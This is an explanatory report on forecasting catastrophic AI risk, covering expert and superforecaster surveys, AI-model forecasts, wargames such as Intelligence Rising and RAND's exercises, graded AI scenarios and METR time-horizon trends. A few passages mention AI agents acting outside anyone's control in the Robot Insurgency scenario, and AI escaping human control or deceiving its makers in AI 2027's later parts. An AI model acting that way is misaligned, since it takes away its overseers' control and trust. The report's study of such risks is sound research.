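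The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons.

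The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in which 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger argued for months, and few changed their minds. Much of the disagreement came from different general views of how the world works, which no single piece of news about AI was likely to change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. A policymaker therefore can't use that record to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

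The tournament has other weaknesses. It closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and some participants later complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how organisers ask for them. Members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when asked for odds and given different examples.

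### What the 2026 expert panel expects

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about major risks, in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that FRI asked them for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

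The panel gave estimates for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) is the source for their estimates without a scenario and for the answers four AI models gave to a similar question in September.

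| Forecasters and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

FRI describes the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios as roughly fivefold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

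These conditional forecasts don't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. A world with slow progress might differ in other ways, for instance because a war had disrupted chip production, and the forecasters may have allowed for such differences.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

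Experts and superforecasters gave this event a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, but only *on the assumption that it happens at all*. Multiplying these figures by the probability that it happens at all gives the unconditional probability. For the experts, who put that probability at 62%, the result is about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. For the superforecasters, it is about 18% and 35%. These results are approximate because they multiply one median by another and assume that "at all" means by the end of 2050.

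Another LEAP question shows how much can depend on resolution criteria. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under FRI's rules this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling was correct, but the suspension was still very informative about how willing governments were to step in.

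### Asking AI models instead

The four AI models in the table (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro) are part of the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched in September 2026. FRI picks models by their scores on a general index of AI capability. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). FRI then takes the plain median of their forecasts. Because models don't get tired, FRI can ask about many more harms and dates than a human panel would tolerate.

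AIRO's forecasts were higher than the experts', particularly for later dates. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, the models' forecast was 8.5% and the experts' was 4.2%. Forecasts also varied between models, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) for an AI catastrophe by 2050.

Almost all of the risk in AIRO's forecast lies after 2030. The models' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe within a year was 0.01%. Their later figures imply that the average yearly risk is about 0.14% for the rest of the period to 2030, peaks at about 0.28% between 2030 and 2050, and falls to about 0.13% between 2050 and 2100.

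Each model also predicted how high the best AI system would score on the capability index six months later, then re-estimated the risk assuming the score was at the 75th percentile of that prediction. Under this assumption, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to around 0.7%.

AIRO's median is less independent than it looks, because all four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models can also find the medians of earlier tournaments on the web, which may pull their answers towards those medians. AIRO's figures can also change within weeks. Its figure for 2050 was 6% at launch, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives it as less than 5% a few weeks later. It is hard to tell whether new information or noise caused the drop.

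### Why some estimates only look contradictory

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI disaster include 62%, 21.5% and 0.3%. Most of the difference comes from what counts as a disaster and the date by which it must happen.

| Forecasters | Harm that counts | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | 1 million deaths or $100 billion, or a social harm on that scale | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
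| LEAP experts | Death of 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% |
| AIRO's models | Death of 10% of humanity | 2050 | 6% |
| 2022 superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people, which is over 800 times the death threshold in the 272-expert Delphi study and over 16 million times LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths.

When a threshold includes money, the financial part is often much easier to reach. For its smaller harms, AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage. At that rate, a million deaths equal $2.2 trillion, while the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues used equals only about 45,000 deaths. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 cost more than $100 billion and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An AI failure that costly would count as catastrophic, because MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to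 use the highest level that any type of harm reached.

For LEAP's smaller disaster, by contrast, the death threshold is much lower than the financial one. At AIRO's rate, 50 deaths equal $110 million, about 1/900 of LEAP's financial threshold. The crash of one AI-controlled airliner could meet the death threshold.

Differences in definition explain only some of the variation between forecasts. LEAP's experts gave roughly 16% to a disaster by 2031, and their threshold in deaths and money was no higher than the Delphi study's. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21% to a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, a year earlier. Part of the gap may arise because the Delphi figure is a mean, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while LEAP's are medians. For the 21% figure, the Delphi experts also assumed no new safeguards, and they gave 12% when they assumed sensible ones. Even so, the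 two groups may really disagree.

No such explanation accounts for the gap between LEAP's forecasts and those of some people inside AI companies. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing *all* humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone who believes that must think the death of a tenth of humanity is at least as likely. LEAP's median expert gives that lesser catastrophe a 2% chance, over a period 14 years longer, so at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong.

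### How good are AI forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes AIRO seriously mainly because AI models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, FRI reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its standard test.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models keep improving. The point is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Another problem is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August had clearly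 beaten that price. A model could therefore do well on those questions by copying it.

Direct contests avoid both problems, and they also show that AI forecasts almost as well as the best humans. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets its ten professionals against a team of the ten best AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a score of zero means a draw and a negative score means the humans won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer gap could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

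This success doesn't automatically carry over to AI catastrophes, because there are no earlier results to look up. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) attributes the success mostly to speed. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week, and it can base almost every part of a forecast on past cases. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one tournament question.

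Agreement between forecasters can also be mistaken for confirmation that they are right. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), an AI system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7%. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. The AI systems reasoned much as a skilled person would, but no one will know until 2040 whether all three were right. This question, unlike one about an AI catastrophe, also has decades of medical research behind it.

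Even a long record of accurate forecasts is little evidence of how well someone estimates very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

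That conclusion is too strong, because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions and one may get luckier questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Checking calibration directly takes even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, that is suspicious, because correct forecasts would produce such a result only 5% of the time. Tournament organisers could therefore catch a habitual exaggerator if they had hundreds of rare events to test. They still couldn't be sure that someone well calibrated on coups and earthquakes would also be well calibrated on AI catastrophes.

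### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. They don't object to the forecasts as research. They argue that a government owes an explanation to the people these restrictions burden, and that a probability isn't an adequate explanation without support from past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record.

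Some researchers think that AI extinction, unlike an asteroid impact, lacks the evidence needed to estimate its probability. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relationship between size and frequency lets them estimate how often a giant one should come. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how much dust it would take to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable series of events or theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the higher AI expert forecasts were at least a hundred times the lower superforecaster ones.

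Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that scoring rules push unsure forecasters to report higher probabilities. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. But 0.5% is the right answer for a person with those beliefs, so this is not really a bias. The worry about who becomes a forecaster is more serious, because there will never be a series of resolved catastrophes that could be used to correct for it.

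The most direct reply is Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and earlier for FRI, points out that everyone in the debate makes forecasts, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". Words like "negligible" mean different things to different people, and numbers make disagreements visible.

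One of her own examples unintentionally shows this. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000 to the current estimate, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The same position would have sounded reasonable if the sceptic had stated it without numbers.

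Hickman also values seeing how a forecast changes over time. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were printing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for tracking forecasts of war, because wars have many precedents and this question was settled within weeks. The argument is weaker for AI extinction, where a rise in the forecast might reflect new evidence or only a change of mood.

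FRI's dashboard might narrow that gap. Harford notes that AIRO also forecasts smaller losses, which people can observe and which may provide evidence about larger ones, much as astronomers extrapolate from small impacts. But titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that AI has caused too few deaths for a reliable trend. Any trend would also describe today's AI, while the worry is about systems that don't exist yet. Forecasts of small harms could show which forecasters understand AI accidents, but probably not how likely a system is to escape human control.

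One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary if the risk is so uncertain. They answered that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. Someone who sees AI companies as imposing a danger on everyone else would put the burden on the companies. Better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about political principle.

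Some decisions depend on the exact probability much less than others. In 2022, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold, but both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the major risks. Halting AI development, however, would impose enormous costs, so whether it was worth it could depend on whether the risk is 3% or 0.01%.

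A planner can also have an accurate probability and still lack the information they need most. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AI forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for. They point out that defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on how likely either is.

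## Do scenarios and wargames predict anything?

Planners preparing for events of unknown probability mostly use scenario planning and wargames. Neither method needs past cases or resolution criteria, so people can apply both to risks that no prediction market could settle. The results still tend to read like predictions, and by 2026 two written scenarios about AI had a reputation as unusually good forecasts.

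### How scenario planning works

Herman Kahn and others pioneered scenario planning at RAND in the 1960s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous. Shell used the method and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors, as Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) recount in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. One success is weak evidence for the method, because companies whose scenarios misled them had little reason to publicise the failure.

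Suppose a national cybersecurity agency wants to replace old software at the country's water companies.

1. *Pick the decision.* The agency has to choose between a ten-year programme and a much more expensive three-year one. Without a decision to make, the exercise easily turns into general talk about the future.
2. *List the driving forces.* These might include how good AI becomes at finding software flaws, who can obtain the strongest models, how many engineers the companies can hire and what insurers demand.
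3. *Choose the uncertain ones.* The agency sets aside forces that it can predict fairly well and forces that hardly affect the choice. Two remain: whether criminals get AI as capable as the defenders', and whether water companies install software fixes promptly.
4. *Build consistent futures.* Two uncertainties with two values each give four futures. Planners write a short history of each and check that it makes sense. If criminals have excellent AI and insurance premiums still fall, the history has to explain why.
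5. *Test the plans.* The agency asks how each programme would do in each future.
6. *Name signposts.* These are observable events that show which future is arriving, such as the first gang to break into a water company through a flaw that AI discovered.

| Future | Ten-year programme | Three-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals lag, companies fix quickly | Works well | Wastes money |
| Criminals lag, companies fix slowly | Some break-ins, at a bearable cost | Works, but costs too much |
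| Criminals keep up, companies fix quickly | The oldest systems fail | Works well |
| Criminals keep up, companies fix slowly | Fails early | Protects most companies in time |

The table may lead the agency to a plan it had not considered, such as replacing the oldest systems within three years and the rest within ten. The agency can find such a plan without probabilities, but it will need at least rough ones to decide whether the plan is worth its price. Some planners attach probabilities to their scenarios for this reason.

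### How a wargame works

Planners decide what everyone does in a scenario, but in a wargame they hand those decisions to players, who often do things the planners would not have thought of.

Each player or team gets a role, with aims, resources and perhaps some private information. In a game about the water companies, one team might play a criminal gang, another a water company and a third the government. Every turn, the teams choose their moves, often without knowing what the others are choosing. The gang might threaten to shut down a city's pumps while the company moves its security staff elsewhere. An umpire then decides what the moves achieve, using fixed rules, dice or personal judgement, and describes the new situation. The organisers can also introduce events that no player caused, such as a drought or a leaked document. In the review afterwards, players explain what they were trying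 to do and what they misunderstood about one another.

Wargames vary greatly in size. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a simple decision game takes an hour or two and may need no umpire, because the players' choices don't change the story. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Red-team exercises that measure uplift are closer to experiments, since they test what people can do with AI's help.

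A wargame or scenario can show that an outcome is possible and what might lead to it. To estimate how likely that outcome is, someone has to weigh it against all other possible futures, including those nobody wrote down. Playing the game many times doesn't solve this. If 30 of 40 games ended in war, that wouldn't mean a real war had a 75% chance of happening, because the count depends on the starting position, the rules and the umpire's decisions, such as whether an attempted theft succeeds.

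Wargames might still predict what people will decide once they are in a particular conflict. Researchers can test those predictions against real conflicts.

### Green's role-play experiments

In 1999, the New Zealand government split its state electricity generator into three competing companies. A private rival, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave, so its executives played the companies' managers in a series of simulated electricity trades. The executives ignored the result because the players behaved so differently from what they had expected, but a Contact manager later said that the role-play "had already foretold the future".

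*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) was the first of two studies that tested role-play properly. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts and a short list of decisions the parties might have made. One set of students picked the decision they thought most likely. Other students each took a role, met in groups and acted out the dispute, usually for up to an hour, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, and 21 of them made forecasts. Across six conflicts, the role-plays were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the students using unaided judgement 28%.

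Critics suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict, and dropped one of the original six, in which one side had no players. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts.

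| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Manufacturer wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about a steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
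| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in every conflict. The most common role-play result was correct in seven of the eight, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. But when Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students and professionals how accurate they expected each method to be, the median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-play (40%).

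A possible explanation is that people find it hard to imagine how two angry parties will react to each other over several rounds. Role-players don't have to imagine it, because they are reacting to each other. Game theorists who took 40 minutes or longer were right slightly less often (30%) than those who were quicker (34%), so spending too little time on the task probably doesn't explain why the game theorists did worse than the role-players.

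Eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models. The lists of possible decisions also made the task easier. For six of the conflicts, the researchers wrote the options after the dispute had ended, so they knew which decision to include. Someone forecasting a live crisis might leave the eventual outcome off the list.

These results cover only existing conflicts in which a few known parties had a lot at stake and were about to make a decision. Role-play may therefore suit one kind of conditional forecast, such as whether a government would take over an AI company if the company announced that it had built AGI. It cannot give the probability that a company will make such an announcement. Green also did not test whether students can play an AI system, whose reactions may not resemble a nurse's or a general's.

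### Forty-three games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a wargame in which countries and companies compete to build very advanced AI. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team invents up to two policy actions and chooses which kinds of AI research to fund. All teams commit to their moves at the same time and may keep them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens and tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

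Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe patterns that recurred in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. If one national bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Rivals cooperated in almost all the games that ended well, but cooperation was hard to achieve and governments usually had to impose it.

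These patterns are plausible, but they are weak evidence about a real AI race. They come from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. During play, they also had to decide whether a government could nationalise a company, whether an advanced AI system was safe, and similar questions. The games therefore partly reflect these three people's beliefs about AI, and the facilitators acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions.

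The players were not typical decision-makers either. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Playing China's leader is presumably harder, particularly for people who have never lived there.

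### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page. Each takes two hours and needs no preparation, so many different groups can play the same crisis. Ten to 16 people, often in the roles of senior US security officials, discuss what the president should do. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The game has two turns, and players get news in the second that changes the problem.

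RAND publishes its findings in the series *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of the scenario Two Moonshots. In the first turn, players learn that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

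The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

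Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found over four runs that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliating against China, for example, would be a disaster if China had nothing to do with the attack.

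These results are poor predictions of what a government would do. Different players facing the same crisis gave opposite advice, and there is no real decision to compare it with. The disagreement is still useful because it shows which facts a government would need first. In Robot Insurgency, players had to know who was behind the attack before they could choose a response. A government that cannot find this out within days can start working on that problem now, however unlikely the full scenario is.

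### Why a detailed story is less likely to come true

Another weakness of written scenarios is that added detail tends to make them more convincing, even though every added step makes them less probable, because a scenario comes true only if all of its steps happen. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a story about an AI race.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened | Probability of the story so far |
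|---|---|---|
| A company automates most of its own programming | 80% | 80% |
| A foreign government steals the system | 70% | 56% |
| The theft becomes public within months | 75% | 42% |
| The US government sends security officials into the company | 80% | 34% |
| The two governments agree to limit AI | 60% | 20% |

Every step is more likely than not, but the whole story has only a one-in-five chance. Most readers would guess higher, because each event gives a reason for the next. An agreement between rivals seems unlikely on its own but natural after a scandal. People sometimes even judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found it even among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break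 off relations, and another group gave a higher chance to the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

It is also a mistake to dismiss an outcome because one story about it is improbable. In the example, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the first four steps fails. If the two governments would still have a 30% chance of agreeing in that case, this adds 20 percentage points to the story's 20%, giving the agreement a 40% chance overall.

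Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) and was the lead author of *AI 2027* (2025), accepts that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he gives several reasons for writing such stories anyway. Detail exposes holes in the plot, helps people arguing about abstractions such as "fast takeoff" see what each of them means, and raises questions the author would not otherwise have asked. Writing the 2021 scenario, for example, led him to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings.

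He adds that someone who writes out a future that seemed crazy may find that every step makes sense, and so take it more seriously. This is the least reliable of his reasons, because every step in the table makes sense too. An author who feels more confident after writing a scenario should multiply the probabilities of its steps before trusting that confidence.

### How accurate were two famous AI scenarios?

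A detailed story will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so it is fairer to grade its claims one by one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) suits this kind of grading because its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". It describes AI progress almost month by month, until AI systems far more capable than people arrive during 2027. That was the authors' single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

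Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the story took about 18 months. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the pace at 70–90% and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Most other forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred.

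| Claim in *AI 2027* | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
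| China brings its AI companies together | By mid-2026 | They still compete |

A single figure for pace depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75% instead of 65%. The forecast of the task time horizon for programming was running at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the published graph contained an error and reality could be compared with either the intended curve or the printed one. More importantly, measuring pace assumes that the world is following the story's path and that only the speed is in doubt. In the story Chinese companies merge, whereas in reality they compete, and a change of speed would not remove that difference.

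The grades also cover only the early part of the scenario. The later parts, in which AI takes over AI research and may escape human control, depend on several technological changes that the early claims do not test. Accurate predictions about revenue and programming are some evidence that the authors understand AI, but much weaker evidence about whether a superhuman system would deceive its makers.

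*What 2026 looks like* has been tested for longer. One reader spent about an hour grading 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully correct. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine claims about 2022 to seven of 16 about 2024. This is still impressive for an essay written before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo foresaw that programs trained to predict text would become chatbots, then write intermediate notes while solving problems, and then act as agents. His estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024 was also close.

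His predictions about society were less accurate. Cleo Nardo reviews both scenarios in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) and finds that the technical claims mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. The 2021 essay predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, including one for a Christian coalition. Neither happened on anything like the scale predicted. Nardo thinks this is because trends in computing and capability are steady enough to extrapolate, while there is no such trend for what voters or the Chinese government will do.

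This division has exceptions. The 2021 essay correctly predicted a fight between the United States and China over computer chips, but expected it in 2024 rather than 2022, when it began. Some of the essay's technical predictions were wrong, including an end to the chip shortage and AI agents that learned by playing the board game Diplomacy. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI propaganda might be more widespread than anyone realises, since people who run fake accounts do not publish their results. At least one of the political failures is therefore partly a lack of evidence about what happened.

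The scenarios predicted AI capabilities well, but they did badly on two risks, propaganda, which is misuse, and the splitting of the internet, which would have been structural harm. These results also suffer from selection bias, because people mostly grade a 2021 essay if it turned out to be interesting. Nobody has graded a fair sample of the AI scenarios written that year.

### Do scenarios help people prepare?

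Most people who run these exercises would say that accuracy is the wrong test. Rich Girven, of RAND, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that the US government probably won't solve the problems of AGI in advance and will make most of its policy during crises, so it should practise for them. Their players asked for backup communications, faster ways to analyse a hostile AI system, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines, all of which would also help against an ordinary cyberattack. *AI 2027* was presented as an attempt to predict, so it can't be defended in this way.

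The defence is reasonable, but researchers could test it and mostly haven't. Shell's success in 1973 does not settle it, and neither do players who say afterwards that they learned a lot. A proper test could, for example, randomly assign half of forty emergency teams to play a wargame and the other half to spend the same two hours reading a briefing on the same dangers. Some months later, all forty would face a simulated crisis. It would have to be new to them, because a team that does well only in the crisis it has rehearsed may be worse off when a different one arrives. Judges who did not know which teams had played the wargame would record how long each team took to act, whether it asked for the right information and how often it had to reverse a decision.

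Researchers could also check whether anyone acted on the games' recommendations. If players in a dozen games asked for backup communications and no agency bought any, the games did not improve preparation. After a real incident, researchers could compare organisations that had held exercises with similar ones that had not. This would be less conclusive than an experiment, because well-run organisations probably hold more exercises and would cope better anyway.

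Any study of a wargame should ask the players, before and after the game, how likely they think the simulated crisis is. A wargame contains no new evidence about the world, although it can show players what their existing beliefs imply. If their estimates rise sharply, they may simply have come to expect the story they acted out. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who helped write its rules, report that running the game made them much more worried about a war over AI.

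## Can trend extrapolation see a capability jump coming?

The claims in *AI 2027* that held up best were mostly about things people had measured for years, such as computing power and programming skill. Trend extrapolation projects such measurements forward without building a narrative around them. A capability jump is a departure from the earlier trend, so the method can't predict one directly. It can estimate when ordinary progress will reach a dangerous level, and it provides a baseline for recognizing a jump that has already happened.

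### How to fit a trend and extend it

The trend AI forecasters cite most is in the task time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a testing group, measures it.

1. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
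2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter.
5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale where each step up is a doubling. Exponential growth then looks like a straight line.

The slope of that line gives the doubling time, *T*. If the horizon is *H*<sub>0</sub> today, then after *t* months it will be

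*H*(*t*) = *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

The table starts from a horizon of one hour.

| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| 3 months | 16 hours | 256 hours | 4,096 hours |

After two years, the seven-month trend gives a horizon of a little over one working day, and the four-month trend gives more than one and a half working weeks. A three-month doubling time would give a horizon four times as long as the four-month trend does. Most of the uncertainty in the forecast therefore comes from *T*, and the estimate of *T* depends on which years the forecaster includes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

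*T* also depends on the tasks. For that update METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. For Claude Opus 4.5, then the best model on the list, the estimate was 320 minutes, with a 95% range of 170 to 729. Such ranges are wide partly because the set has few long tasks. Only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human time for 26 of those instead of measuring it.

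Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model that moves quickly through the easier range will seem to have jumped in capability.

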